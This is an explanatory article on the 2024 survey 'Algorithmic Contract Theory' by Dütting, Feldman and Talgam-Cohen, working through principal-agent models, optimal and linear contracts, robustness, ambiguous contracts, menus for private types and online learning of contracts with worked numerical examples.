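# "Algorithmic Contract Theory: A Survey" by Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen

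## The survey, its basic model and its influence

In economics, a contract is a rule that fixes a payment for each outcome the parties can observe. The principal offers the payments and benefits from the result, while the agent does the work and bears its cost. The principal usually sees the result but not the work, so an agent paid a flat fee has little reason to try hard. Economists call this problem moral hazard, or hidden action, and contract theory is the study of payment rules that reduce it. Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström received the 2016 Nobel Prize in economics for their work in the field. Researchers in algorithmic contract theory, a younger branch within computer science, also ask how hard a good contract is to compute, how much less the principal earns from a simple contract than from the best one, and how a principal can learn a good contract from data.

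*Algorithmic Contract Theory* (2024), a survey of about 200 pages, is the most comprehensive account of that branch. Paul Dütting (Google Research, Switzerland), Michal Feldman (Tel Aviv University) and Inbal Talgam-Cohen (Tel Aviv University and the Technion) wrote it to introduce computer scientists to the basic concepts of contract theory and to give an overview of the new work. They posted it on the preprint server arXiv on 20 December 2024, and the journal *Foundations and Trends in Theoretical Computer Science* published it on 31 December.

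The survey's opening example is a website owner who hires a designer through a freelancing platform. A lump sum gives the designer no stake in the quality of the site, and the platform's ratings help little because they tend to be inflated. The owner could instead pay according to the rise in visitors or revenue. The design problem is to decide which measures the payment should depend on and how large it should be.

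### From tutorials to a survey

The survey grew out of two tutorials. One of them, *Contract Theory* (Dütting and Talgam-Cohen, 2019), was a two-hour introduction given on 24 June at EC, the main conference on economics and computation, for listeners who knew auctions but had never seriously considered contracts. Dütting and Talgam-Cohen argued that contract theory was perhaps the most notable area of economics that computer scientists had not yet studied systematically. They gave two reasons to start. Many classic applications, such as hiring and insurance, were moving to online marketplaces. The economic theory of contracts also had the same gaps that computer scientists had spent 15 to 20 years filling for auctions. It left out computation and concentrated on optimal designs, even complicated ones.

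A second tutorial followed in 2022 at STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing. By then a community was forming. In a talk that June, *Algorithmic contract theory*, Talgam-Cohen (2022) said that mechanisms, which the field had long studied, give people a reason to report an algorithm's input truthfully, while contracts give them a reason to carry out its output. In July, a workshop at EC 2022 in Boulder included talks on payments for protecting ecosystems and on delegated search, two topics that the survey also discusses.

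The research is older than the survey. In 2006 Moshe Babaioff, Feldman and Noam Nisan introduced "combinatorial agency", a model in which a principal must decide which members of a team to pay for a joint project. Chien-Ju Ho, Aleksandrs Slivkins and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan treated the choice of contracts on crowdsourcing platforms as a problem of learning by trial. In 2019 Dütting, Tim Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen measured how far a fixed-share contract can fall short of the optimal one. Feldman (2025), in *Combinatorial Contract Design*, credits the first with pioneering the agenda and the other two with shaping it early on. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen thus all helped to make the field they describe, and the survey probably reflects an insider's choice of papers. They explain in a footnote that they present only a sample of papers from the main lines of research because so much work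 had appeared.

### Contracts among other incentive problems

Dütting and colleagues define their subject using the economist Bernard Salanié's classification of interactions between an informed party and an uninformed one. Salanié sorts these interactions by whether the hidden information is who the informed party is (a hidden type) or what that party does (a hidden action), and by which party moves first.

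| | Uninformed party moves first | Informed party moves first |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden type | Mechanism design | Information design |
| Hidden action | Contract design | Not studied |

An auction is an example of mechanism design. The auctioneer announces the rules without knowing what the object is worth to each bidder, and the bidders respond. A defence lawyer who knows whether the client is guilty and arranges the arguments to win an acquittal faces a problem of information design. A brand that hires a social media influencer faces a problem of contract design. The brand proposes payments that depend on the number of views, and the influencer then decides how much effort to put in. Salanié found it hard to imagine a real application for the empty cell and knew of no paper on it.

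The table simplifies the literature. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen acknowledge that not everyone uses these three names for these three problems, and that real problems can combine them. Their survey has a chapter on agents with both a hidden type and a hidden action. Still, the table shows why contracts needed separate treatment, since most earlier work in computer science had dealt with the problems in its top row.

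Contract theory is also distinct from smart contracts, which are agreements that carry out their own terms automatically, often on a blockchain. Contract theorists study which terms to choose, and their answers apply equally to agreements on paper.

### The twelve chapters

Chapter 2 of the survey presents the basic model. Chapter 3 covers optimal contracts, which maximize the principal's expected reward minus payment, and chapter 4 covers linear contracts, which pay the agent a fixed share of the reward. Chapter 5, the longest at 57 of roughly 185 pages of text, covers problems with many actions, agents, outcomes or principals. Chapter 6 adds agents with private types, and chapter 7 is about learning contracts from data. Chapter 8 treats exams and classification algorithms as contracts with the people they assess. Chapter 9 covers contracts whose terms the principal deliberately leaves vague.

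Chapter 10 takes environmental protection as a case study in contracts for the social good. More than 550 programmes worldwide pay landowners and others to look after ecosystems, at a combined cost of over 36 billion dollars a year, and their effectiveness varies widely. The chapter includes a result by Wanyi Dai Li, Itai Ashlagi and Irene Lo for a model in which a landowner's cost of preserving extra forest grows with the square of the amount. A flat price per unit of forest, set at half the unit's conservation value, then gives the principal at least half of what the best possible contract would. Because the landowner's action is observable in this model, it is not strictly a moral hazard problem.

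Chapter 11 covers three neighbouring fields. Scoring rules reward forecasters in a way that encourages them to report honestly and sometimes to put effort into research. In delegation, the principal cannot pay the agent and can only commit to which of the agent's proposals to accept. In information design, an informed party chooses what to reveal to the one who acts. For example, a principal who understands a task better than the agent can send signals about it alongside the contract. Chapter 12 closes with future work, including contracts that unfold over time and contracts under which the principal can pay to inspect the agent's work.

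### The principal-agent model

The agent can take one of n actions, and action i costs the agent cᵢ ≥ 0. Each action leads at random to one of m outcomes. Outcome j brings the principal a reward rⱼ ≥ 0. A matrix with n rows and m columns holds the probabilities: qᵢⱼ is the chance of outcome j when the agent takes action i. The expected reward of action i is therefore

Rᵢ = Σⱼ qᵢⱼ rⱼ,

and its welfare, the surplus the two parties have to share, is Wᵢ = Rᵢ − cᵢ. In the basic model the principal knows all these numbers. What stays hidden is the action the agent actually took.

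A contract is a list of payments t = (t₁, …, tₘ), one for each outcome, none of them negative. Payments have to depend on outcomes because the principal cannot see actions. An outcome therefore does double duty, as the thing the principal wants and as the only evidence of what the agent did. Under contract t, action i brings the agent an expected payment of

Tᵢ = Σⱼ qᵢⱼ tⱼ.

The agent's expected utility is Tᵢ − cᵢ and the principal's is Rᵢ − Tᵢ. Together they equal the surplus, Wᵢ. A contract divides this surplus and also determines its size by influencing which action the agent takes.

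The principal moves first and commits to t. The agent responds with the action that maximises Tᵢ − cᵢ, chance determines the outcome, and the principal pays what the contract specifies. Dütting and colleagues call the agent's choice incentive compatible, meaning that no other action would leave the agent better off. The agent must also be free to decline the work, so they assume that action 1 costs nothing. Since payments are never negative, the agent can always get at least zero by choosing it.

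When two actions are equally good for the agent, by convention the agent takes the one the principal prefers. This assumption makes little difference, because a slight change in the payments would turn the agent's indifference into a strict preference. Some authors instead include a recommended action in the contract. This also allows a useful relaxation, in which the agent follows the recommendation as long as no other action would gain the agent more than a small amount ε.

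The survey's running example has three actions and three outcomes.

| | Outcome 1 (reward 0) | Outcome 2 (reward 1) | Outcome 3 (reward 7) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Action 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Action 3 | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 2 |

Action 1 amounts to doing nothing. The expected reward is 1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · 7 = 4 for action 2 and 1/6 · 1 + 5/6 · 7 = 6 for action 3. Subtracting the costs gives welfare of 0, 3 and 4 respectively, so action 3 is best for the two parties together.

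Suppose the principal offers the contract (0, 1, 3), which lists the payments for outcomes 1, 2 and 3. The expected payments are 0 for action 1, 1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · 3 = 2 for action 2, and 1/6 · 1 + 5/6 · 3 = 8/3 for action 3. After costs, the three actions would leave the agent with 0, 1 and 2/3, so the agent chooses action 2. In expectation, the principal receives 4, pays 2 and keeps 2.

This example illustrates moral hazard. Moving from action 2 to action 3 would cost the agent 1 more but raise the expected payment by only 2/3, so the agent chooses action 2. The principal would have gained from action 3, which would have left the principal 6 − 8/3 = 10/3 under the same contract. But the principal cannot demand action 3, since outcomes 2 and 3 can each follow from either action.

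### Why payments cannot be negative

The ban on negative payments, called limited liability, means that money goes only from the principal to the agent. Without it, the problem has a trivial solution, which economists call selling the project to the agent. The principal charges the agent a price W equal to the highest welfare any action can produce and hands over the entire reward, so the contract is tⱼ = rⱼ − W. The agent's expected utility from action i is then Wᵢ − W, which is zero for the welfare-maximising action and negative for any worse one. The agent therefore chooses the best action and breaks even, while the principal receives W whatever the outcome.

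In the example, W is 4, and the payments become −4, −3 and 3. The agent takes action 3, which costs 2. With probability 5/6 the agent receives 3, for a net gain of 1. With probability 1/6 the agent has to pay the principal 3, for a net loss of 5. The agent's expected gain is therefore zero, and the principal keeps 4 for certain, twice as much as under (0, 1, 3). Few freelancers could or would accept such a contract. Dütting and colleagues object that it ignores the asymmetry between the parties, since the wealthier one is usually better placed to bear the risk.

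Limited liability is one of two standard ways to rule this out. The other, common in economics since the 1970s, is to allow negative payments but assume that the agent is risk-averse and so dislikes uncertain income. The survey assumes that both parties are risk-neutral, so only expected values matter. It justifies this as the natural starting point by pointing to the central role of risk-neutral models in research between economics and computer science. The basic model therefore leaves out insurance, meaning steady pay that protects a worker from bad luck, which is a large part of what the classic risk-averse models are about.

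They also assume a finite list of actions, where many economists let effort vary continuously. With continuous effort and a risk-averse agent, economists often check only that small changes in effort would not help the agent. This shortcut is valid under extra conditions on the probabilities. One of these, the monotone likelihood ratio property, recurs throughout the field. It requires that, for any two actions, a higher outcome be stronger evidence of the costlier action. The example satisfies it for actions 2 and 3. Outcome 2 is a third as likely under action 3 as under action 2, and outcome 3 is five thirds as likely.

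A finite list suits computer scientists because it gives the problem a definite size. They call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in n, m and the number of digits needed to write the inputs. An efficient algorithm is strongly polynomial if its number of arithmetic steps depends only on n and m.

### Reception

Two years after publication, the survey serves mainly as the general reference for more specialised work. *Auctions with Contract Design* (2026), which studies agents who compete until a single winner is selected, cites it as the comprehensive treatment of the field. The survey is also used in teaching. A tutorial at ACM EC 2026 in Rome lists it among its selected references, and the reading list for a four-lecture course on algorithmic contract theory includes it as the only survey, alongside a dozen research papers.

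Feldman presents the 2025 article as a complement to the 2024 survey, with more detail on a single agent who combines several actions, on teams whose members either work or shirk, and on teams whose members each have several actions. The article leaves out problems with complex outcomes or several principals, so the 2024 survey remains the fuller guide to these. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen then wrote a 16-page version for newcomers, *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026). It reuses the three-action example, including the contract (0, 1, 3), and refers readers to the longer survey for more topics and detail. It only mentions ambiguous contracts and agents with private types briefly, at the end. One of its three opening examples has a new emphasis, with a brand paying an AI agent by results instead of by the token.

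These two publications show that the survey's framework has lasted, but they are weak evidence of its influence on others, since its own authors wrote them. Novikov (2026) gives a more distant view in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, which compares Western mechanism design with a parallel tradition that began in Soviet control theory. He writes that the combinatorial agency model started the computational branch of contract theory and that the survey "codified" it. This assessment is one sentence in a 132-page book, and Novikov discloses having used language models heavily to collect and organise the material, so it should carry less weight than a specialist's close reading would. "Codified" still fits, because the main models and many of the theorems were in print before December 2024, and the survey added a common notation and an overview of the field. It is harder to tell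 whether the survey also drew in new researchers, because the field was already growing too fast for it to cover in full.

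## Optimal contracts, simple contracts and robustness

In the three-action example, the contract (0, 1, 3) leaves the principal with 2, although the best action creates a surplus of 4. To find a better contract, the principal can work out the cheapest contract that would induce each action.

### One linear program per action

For a given action i, the problem is to

minimise Σⱼ qᵢⱼ tⱼ

subject to Σⱼ qᵢⱼ tⱼ − cᵢ ≥ Σⱼ qₖⱼ tⱼ − cₖ for every other action k, and tⱼ ≥ 0 for every outcome j.

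The principal minimises the expected payment. The first set of constraints makes the agent willing to choose action i over every alternative, and the second is limited liability, which keeps the payments non-negative. The objective and constraints are linear in the payments, so this is a linear program, which standard algorithms solve in polynomial time. The principal solves one such program for each of the n actions, subtracts each minimum payment from the expected reward Rᵢ, and picks the action with the largest difference. Dütting and colleagues credit the method to Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1983). Since each program has only n − 1 constraints besides non-negativity, some optimal contract pays for at most n − 1 outcomes, even if there are thousands.

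In the example, action 1 needs no payment and brings the principal nothing. Action 2 costs the agent 1, and the contract (0, 2, 0) induces it at an expected payment of exactly 1, which leaves the principal 4 − 1 = 3. For action 3, the constraint that rules out action 2 is

t₂/6 + 5t₃/6 − 2 ≥ t₂/2 + t₃/2 − 1,

which simplifies to t₃ ≥ t₂ + 3. The cheapest solution is (0, 0, 3). Its expected payment is 5/6 · 3 = 2.5, so the principal keeps 6 − 2.5 = 3.5. This is the optimal contract. The agent earns 0.5 more than the cost of the work, because any smaller payment would make action 2 more attractive.

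The contract pays only for outcome 3 because that outcome is the best evidence of action 3. Suppose a contract also paid for outcome 2, which points to action 2. The principal could move that money to outcome 3, keeping the expected payment for action 3 the same while lowering the expected payment for action 2. Whenever the agent has just two options besides doing nothing, the same argument yields an optimal contract with a single payment. With more options, different outcomes may be the best evidence against different alternatives.

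Some actions are impossible to induce with any contract. Suppose the agent had a fourth action that led to outcome 2 with probability 1/3 and to outcome 3 with probability 2/3. Tossing a fair coin to choose between actions 2 and 3 gives the same probabilities at an average cost of 1.5. If the fourth action cost more than that, the agent would be better off with action 2 or action 3 under every contract. Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Katz proved in 1991 that a contract can induce an action exactly when no mixture of the other actions gives the same probabilities over outcomes at a lower average cost. The harder half of the proof uses linear programming duality. If no payments satisfy all the constraints, then some weighted sum of the constraints is a contradiction, and the weights, rescaled to sum to 1, give the lower-cost mixture.

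### What is wrong with optimal contracts

Dütting and colleagues first object that optimal contracts are hard to interpret. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2018) gives an example with four actions and six outcomes, which are worth 1, 1.1, 4.9, 5, 5.1 and 5.2 to the principal. The optimal payments for these outcomes are roughly 0, 0, 0.15, 3.93, 2.04 and 0, which would be difficult to justify to the person working under the contract.

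This contract also pays nothing for the best outcome. The survey gives a simpler example of the same defect. If a salesperson makes some effort, at a cost of 1, they sell 3 units with probability 1/3 and 12 units with probability 2/3. If they make full effort, at a cost of 2, they sell 9 units with probability 1/3 and 12 units with probability 2/3. The optimal contract pays 6 for selling 9 units and nothing for selling 12. A sale of 12 units is equally likely at either effort level, so the principal can't infer the effort from it, whereas a sale of 9 units is possible only with full effort. In practice, a salesperson who sold 12 units would have reason to hide or cancel three orders. The model rules this out by assuming that the agent cannot tamper with the outcome.

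Optimal contracts are also sensitive to errors in the inputs. Under (0, 0, 3), the agent is indifferent between actions 2 and 3, since both give him an expected utility of 0.5. If the true chance of outcome 3 under action 2 is 0.51 instead of 0.5, the agent prefers action 2, and the principal's expected gain drops from 3.5 to about 2.5. Paying 3.1 for outcome 3 would prevent this switch at little expense. However, the principal would have to know roughly how large the error might be, and with many outcomes it is less obvious which payments to raise.

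### The geometry of linear contracts

A linear contract avoids the first two problems because the agent's share α is the same for every outcome and a better result always means higher pay. Action i gives the agent αRᵢ − cᵢ, which is a straight line in α with slope Rᵢ and intercept −cᵢ. In the example, the three lines are 0, 4α − 1 and 6α − 2. The agent chooses the action whose line is highest, which is action 1 for α below 1/4, action 2 from 1/4 up to 1/2, and action 3 from 1/2 upwards.

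The principal keeps (1 − α)Rᵢ. As long as the agent's action stays the same, a larger share only costs the principal money. The only shares worth considering are therefore those at which the agent switches to a more productive action. If we number the actions in the order in which their lines become the highest, the switch to action i comes at

αᵢ = (cᵢ − cᵢ₋₁) / (Rᵢ − Rᵢ₋₁).

The principal keeps 3/4 · 4 = 3 at α = 1/4 and 1/2 · 6 = 3 at α = 1/2. Both shares are optimal among linear contracts, but they yield less than the 3.5 from (0, 0, 3). An algorithm can find the best share by checking at most n switching points. No linear contract can induce an action whose line is never the highest, even if a more complicated contract could.

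Some linear contract is optimal for the principal in the important case where a project can only succeed or fail and failure is worth zero.

### How far linear contracts can fall short

Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen measured the loss in the worst case. They compared what the principal keeps under the optimal contract with what the principal keeps under the best linear one, and found the largest possible ratio between the two:

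- With n actions, the largest ratio is exactly n.
- If the highest expected reward is H times the lowest, the largest ratio grows in proportion to log H.
- If the highest cost is C times the lowest, the largest ratio grows in proportion to log C.
- With three or more outcomes and no other restriction, there is no limit.

The proof that the ratio never exceeds n uses the switching points. When the agent moves from action i − 1 to action i, welfare rises by at most (1 − αᵢ)Rᵢ, which is what the principal keeps at that switching point. Adding up these increases shows that the highest welfare is at most the sum of what the principal keeps at the switching points. There are at most n switching points, so one of them leaves the principal at least 1/n of the highest welfare. No contract can leave the principal more than the highest welfare, because the payment must cover the agent's cost.

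To show that the ratio can get arbitrarily close to n, they constructed a family of examples in which every switching point is equally bad for the principal. Action i has expected reward 1/εⁱ⁻¹ and welfare i − ε(i − 1), for a small ε > 0. With n = 3 and ε = 0.1, the three actions have expected rewards 1, 10 and 100 and welfares 1, 1.9 and 2.8.

| | Expected reward | Cost | Welfare | Smallest share that induces it | Principal keeps |
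|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Action 2 | 10 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Action 3 | 100 | 97.2 | 2.8 | 0.99 | 1 |

The principal can keep at most 1 under a linear contract, whatever share it offers the agent. Each action in this example leads to its own outcome with certainty, so a general contract can pay 97.2 for the third outcome and nothing otherwise, which leaves the principal with the full welfare of 2.8. The ratio between these two payoffs approaches 3 as ε shrinks.

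Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen regard these bounds as surprisingly good news, because a linear contract does very badly only if there are many actions and a huge spread in both expected rewards and costs. Their examples support this. With ε = 0.1, a tenfold loss takes eleven actions and expected rewards that range from 1 to 10 billion. With ε = 0.5, it takes nineteen actions and a range from 1 to about 262,000. But for a problem with five actions, the bound guarantees the principal only a fifth of the optimum, which is too weak to reassure someone choosing a real contract. The bounds are therefore more useful for identifying when linear contracts are dangerous than for predicting how well they usually do.

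Allowing slightly richer contracts does not improve the worst case much. In problems with n actions, the optimal contract can still be n − 1 times better for the principal than the best contract that never pays less for a better outcome. In some problems, even the optimal contract gives the principal only about 1/n of the highest welfare, so simplicity is not the only source of loss.

### Linear contracts as the best guarantee

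Another defence of linear contracts assumes that the principal has incomplete information. The principal considers every situation consistent with the available information and chooses the contract with the highest worst-case payoff. Economists call such a contract max-min optimal.

Gabriel Carroll (2015) assumed that the principal knows some of the agent's actions, while the agent may have any number of others. He proved that a linear contract is then max-min optimal. The proof compares any contract t with a linear contract that has the same expected payment for the known action the agent would choose under t. If that action has expected reward R and expected payment T, the linear contract pays the agent a share α = T/R of the reward.

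The linear contract can do worse than this only if the agent switches to an unknown action with a lower expected reward, say λR with λ < 1. But there could then be another unknown action, with the same cost, that yields the known action's outcomes with probability λ and nothing otherwise. Under t, the agent would prefer this action to all the known ones, and the principal would get no more than under the linear contract. So for every unknown action that makes the linear contract do worse, there is another that makes t do at least as badly.

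Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen proved a similar theorem under different assumptions. Their principal knows all the actions, their costs and their expected rewards, but not the probabilities of the outcomes. Under a linear contract these probabilities don't matter, because both parties' expected utilities depend only on the expected rewards. Under any other contract they may matter, and the worst case can put all the probability on the lowest and highest rewards. The contract then works like a straight line between its payments for those two rewards. If this line starts above zero, the principal can remove the fixed part without harming incentives, which leaves a linear contract.

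Dütting and colleagues point out in their 2026 introduction that the two proofs have the same form. Both show that for any non-linear contract, there is a situation in which it does no better than some linear contract does in the linear contract's worst case. Both theorems require the lowest reward to be zero. Otherwise, the best guarantee may come from a contract that combines a share of the reward with a fixed amount.

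The three-action example shows how the two kinds of ignorance differ. Suppose first that the principal knows only the expected rewards. In the worst case for the contract (0, 0, 3), action 2 leads to outcome 3 with probability 4/7 and action 3 does so with probability 6/7. The agent then chooses action 2, and the principal keeps 16/7, or about 2.29. The linear contracts still guarantee the principal 3. Now suppose instead that the agent may have unknown actions. A share α guarantees the agent at least 6α − 2 from action 3, so the agent would choose another action only if its expected reward were at least 6 − 2/α. The principal is therefore guaranteed at least (1 − α)(6 − 2/α), which is largest when α is about 0.58.

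| What the principal knows | Best share | Guarantee from that share | Guarantee from (0, 0, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1/4 or 1/2 | 3 | 3.5 |
| All costs and expected rewards, but not the probabilities | 1/4 or 1/2 | 3 | 2.29 |
| The three actions, but not whether there are others | 0.58 | 1.07 | 0.67 |

A linear contract is best in both cases of ignorance, but the right share and the size of the guarantee depend heavily on which worst case the principal fears. A principal who prepares for unknown actions gives up more than half of the reward to secure about 1.07, which is a lot to give up if the agent has only the three known actions. Carroll saw the model as a way to express precisely how a principal can obtain a guarantee from very little information, and did not mean it literally.

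The result also depends on the principal choosing a single contract. In 2023, Ashwin Kambhampati showed that the principal in Carroll's model can usually guarantee a strictly higher expected gain by drawing the agent's share at random from several linear contracts. Randomizing helps because the most damaging unknown action varies with the share, and the worst case has to be fixed before the share is drawn. Carroll's theorem therefore supports paying the agent a share of the reward, but it does not show that one fixed share is the best protection.

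### A price for forests

The conservation result of Li, Ashlagi and Lo combines both defences of linear contracts, since it gives an approximation bound that holds without knowledge of the landowner's costs. In the simplest example, a single landowner would otherwise preserve nothing, each unit of forest is worth v to the principal, and preserving x units costs the landowner kx². The highest possible welfare is then v²/(4k).

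At a price of v/2 per unit, the landowner preserves v/4k units. The principal gains v/2 on each unit, or v²/8k in total. This is half of the highest welfare, and so at least half of what the principal could gain from any contract. The principal can set this price without knowing k, but the guarantee depends on the cost being quadratic.

### Contracts left vague on purpose

In the max-min results, the principal judges contracts by their worst case. Dütting, Feldman, Daniel Peretz and Larry Samuelson reversed the roles in *Ambiguous Contracts* (2024). An ambiguous contract is a set of contracts, any of which the principal may apply, and the agent judges each action by its worst case over the set. Similarly, if a teacher announces that an exam will cover one of two chapters without saying which, a cautious student will study both.

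Suppose a job has two parts. Doing both costs the agent 1, and neglecting either one costs nothing. There are two kinds of success, each worth 4.

| | Failure (reward 0) | Success A (reward 4) | Success B (reward 4) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1: neglect part B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Action 2: neglect part A | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Action 3: do both parts | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

An ordinary contract has to make action 3 better for the agent than both other actions. This requires a payment of at least 2 for each kind of success, so the principal keeps 4 − 2 = 2. The principal would earn just as much by paying nothing and letting the agent neglect one part.

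Now suppose the principal announces that one of two contracts will apply, one paying 2 only for success A and the other paying 2 only for success B. If the agent neglects part A, the first contract pays nothing, and if the agent neglects part B, the second pays nothing. Doing both parts earns an expected payment of 1 under either contract, exactly the cost. The agent is indifferent and by convention takes action 3, so the principal keeps the entire welfare of 3. Both contracts have the same expected payment when the agent does the whole job, so the agent has no reason to suspect that the principal prefers one of them.

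With n actions, the largest possible ratio of the principal's payoff from the best ambiguous contract to her payoff from the best ordinary one is between n − 1 and n. The upper bound follows from the bound for linear contracts, because a linear contract already guarantees her 1/n of the highest welfare, and even an ambiguous contract cannot give her more than all of it. In the example, if a neglectful agent succeeds with probability p instead of 1/2 and success is worth 1/(1 − p)², the ratio is 2 − p, which approaches the lower bound of n − 1 = 2 as p approaches 0.

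Ambiguity also makes the individual contracts simpler. Each unwanted action needs only one contract in the set to deter it, and the best such contract pays only for the outcome that gives the strongest evidence against that action. The principal can find the payments by comparing likelihoods and doing one division per unwanted action, without solving a linear program.

The principal gains nothing from ambiguity about which contract applies if, of any two contracts in the class, one pays at least as much as the other for every outcome. The least generous contract in any set from such a class is the worst case for every action, so the principal could offer it alone. Linear contracts have this property, so being vague about the agent's share does not help the principal.

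The gain also disappears if the agent can randomise. In the example, an agent who tosses a coin between actions 1 and 2 expects a payment of 1/2 under either contract, at no cost. To make action 3 as attractive, the principal would have to double both payments, and would then keep 2, as with an ordinary contract. Dütting, Feldman, Peretz and Samuelson proved that randomisation always removes the gain, because some weighted average of the contracts in the set, offered openly, would do just as well for the principal. Ambiguity therefore helps the principal only if the agent is pessimistic about which contract will apply but does not randomise to protect against it. A principal who reuses an ambiguous contract may also reveal a pattern, which the one-off model leaves out.

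### Open questions

In the survey, Dütting and colleagues ask whether a strongly polynomial algorithm can find an optimal contract. Solving the n linear programs by standard methods does not provide one, because the running time depends on the number of digits in the inputs. Steve Smale included the same question about linear programming in general in his 1998 list of major unsolved problems. The question might be easier for contracts, especially under extra conditions on the probabilities. The 2026 introduction repeats the method of n linear programs and mentions no strongly polynomial algorithm, so the question appears to remain open.

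A smaller gap concerns problems with only two outcomes, both of positive value. The optimal contract in such a problem can be nearly twice as good as the best linear one, but the survey leaves open whether the ratio can be higher.

There has been more progress on ambiguous contracts of bounded size. The best ambiguous contract may need a separate contract for each of the n − 1 unwanted actions, which is a lot to present to an agent. In *Succinct Ambiguous Contracts* (2025), Dütting, Feldman and Rashti limit the set to k contracts. The principal divides the unwanted actions into k groups and uses one contract to deter each group. A contract that deters several actions may need more than one payment, which makes it less simple. The number of possible groupings can also grow exponentially with n, so trying them all is impractical for large problems.

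The theory of ambiguous contracts with several agents is less developed. Each agent would have to consider the worst contract and how the other agents will respond to the same ambiguity. In 2026, Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen still list ambiguous contracts among the partially explored directions.

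## Private types, learning, classifiers and AI agents

So far the principal has known what each action costs the agent and how likely each action is to lead to each outcome. In practice the agent often knows this better than the principal does. A freelancer, for example, usually has a better idea than the client of how long a website will take to build. Dütting and colleagues model this with a private type, which determines the agent's costs and outcome probabilities. The principal knows only how common each type is.

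### Menus of contracts

The principal can now gain by offering a menu of contracts, from which the agent picks one before starting work. Equivalently, the principal can ask the agent for his type and assign him a contract based on his answer, with the contracts designed so that the agent does best by answering truthfully.

The survey illustrates this with an example by Tal Alon, Dütting and Talgam-Cohen. Each unit of effort costs a low-cost agent 1 and a high-cost agent 3, and the two types are equally common.

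| | Reward | Units of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Action 2 | 20 | 1 |
| Action 3 | 20 or 35, equally likely | 3 |
| Action 4 | 35 | 10 |

If the principal could see the type, she would induce action 3 from both agents. She would pay the low-cost agent 6 and the high-cost agent 18 for a reward of 35, and nothing otherwise. That would leave her 24.5 or 18.5, which is 21.5 on average. But if she put both contracts on a menu, the low-cost agent would also take the one that pays 18. He would then even prefer action 4, since 18 − 10 = 8 is more than 9 − 3 = 6, and the principal's average would drop to 17.75. (The survey gives 18.5, because it assumes that he stays with action 3.)

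The best menu pairs a contract that pays 10 for a reward of 35 with one that pays 3 for a reward of 20. The high-cost agent takes the second contract, chooses action 2 and breaks even. The low-cost agent could earn 3 − 1 = 2 from that contract, so the first must also be worth 2 to him. The principal keeps 22.5 from the low-cost agent and 17 from the high-cost agent, or 19.75 on average. Not knowing the agent's type costs her 1.75, because she settles for less work from the high-cost agent and overpays the low-cost one.

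She can do slightly better with a lottery. Her average rises to 19.875 if a coin toss decides whether the low-cost agent's contract is (0, 1, 5) or (0, 0, 14), where the numbers are the payments for rewards of 0, 20 and 35.

The gain here is tiny, but lotteries make the best menu much easier to approximate. Matteo Castiglioni, Alberto Marchesi and Nicola Gatti proved that, without lotteries, approximating the best menu to within any constant factor is NP-hard, even when the numbers of actions and outcomes are fixed. Each type can choose a contract meant for another, and the resulting conflicts between contracts can encode a hard graph problem. With lotteries, an efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best menu, because the probabilities can vary continuously and the algorithm can therefore use linear or convex programming.

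### From many dimensions to one

A general type specifies a cost and a set of probabilities for each action. In the example, the types differ in only one number, the cost per unit of effort. Restricting types to differ in a single number makes many auction problems much easier, so it might also help here.

Castiglioni, Junjie Chen, Minming Li, Haifeng Xu and Song Zuo proved that in general it does not. They turn any problem with n actions, m outcomes and k types into a one-dimensional problem with kn + 1 actions, m + 1 outcomes and k + 1 types. Each pair of an old action and an old type becomes a new action. Exponentially spaced parameters ensure that an agent of a given new type only considers the actions made from the matching old type. A good contract or menu for the new problem can be converted into one that is almost as good for the old problem.

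An efficient algorithm for one-dimensional types would therefore also solve the general problem, so approximating the best menu to within any constant factor is NP-hard in one dimension too. Alon, Dütting and Talgam-Cohen had found an efficient algorithm for one-dimensional types when the number of actions is fixed. The two results are compatible because the construction multiplies the number of actions by k.

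Uncertainty about the agent's type can also bring linear contracts closer to the optimum. Alon, Dütting, Yingkai Li and Talgam-Cohen showed that if the density of the cost per unit of effort never increases as the cost rises from zero, a linear contract gives the principal at least half of what the optimal menu without lotteries would, however many actions there are. The worst cases for an agent of known type require costs and rewards to be finely tuned to each other, and that tuning can't hold as closely across a spread of types.

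Their more general theorem covers other distributions, but its bound can be very loose. In one of the survey's examples, it guarantees the principal about 2 per cent of the highest welfare from a linear contract with a share of 4/5, while a direct calculation gives 32 per cent.

### Learning from outcomes alone

A principal who doesn't know how common each type is has to learn from experience. Ho, Slivkins and Vaughan introduced the standard model of this problem. In each of S rounds, the principal posts a contract, an agent of random type takes the action that is best for him, and the principal sees only the outcome. Rewards, costs and payments lie between 0 and 1. Her regret is the total expected utility she loses compared with using the best single contract in every round.

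*The Sample Complexity of Online Contract Design* (Zhu, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives nearly matching upper and lower bounds on regret. For general contracts with m outcomes, the worst-case regret of any algorithm is at least of order S^(1−1/(m+2)), and the paper's algorithm achieves √m · S^(1−1/(2m+1)) up to logarithmic factors. For linear contracts, the best achievable regret is of order S^(2/3), whatever the number of outcomes.

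With ten outcomes and a million rounds, and ignoring constants, these formulas give a regret of at least 316,000 for general contracts and about 10,000 for linear ones. The linear figure is an average loss of about 0.01 per round. With general contracts, the principal would need at least 10²⁴ rounds to bring the average that low.

The two figures have different benchmarks, however. A principal who learns the best linear contract still loses the difference in payoff between it and the best general contract. In the three-action example from the basic model, scaled so that the highest reward is 1, this difference is 0.5/7 per round, or about 71,000 over a million rounds.

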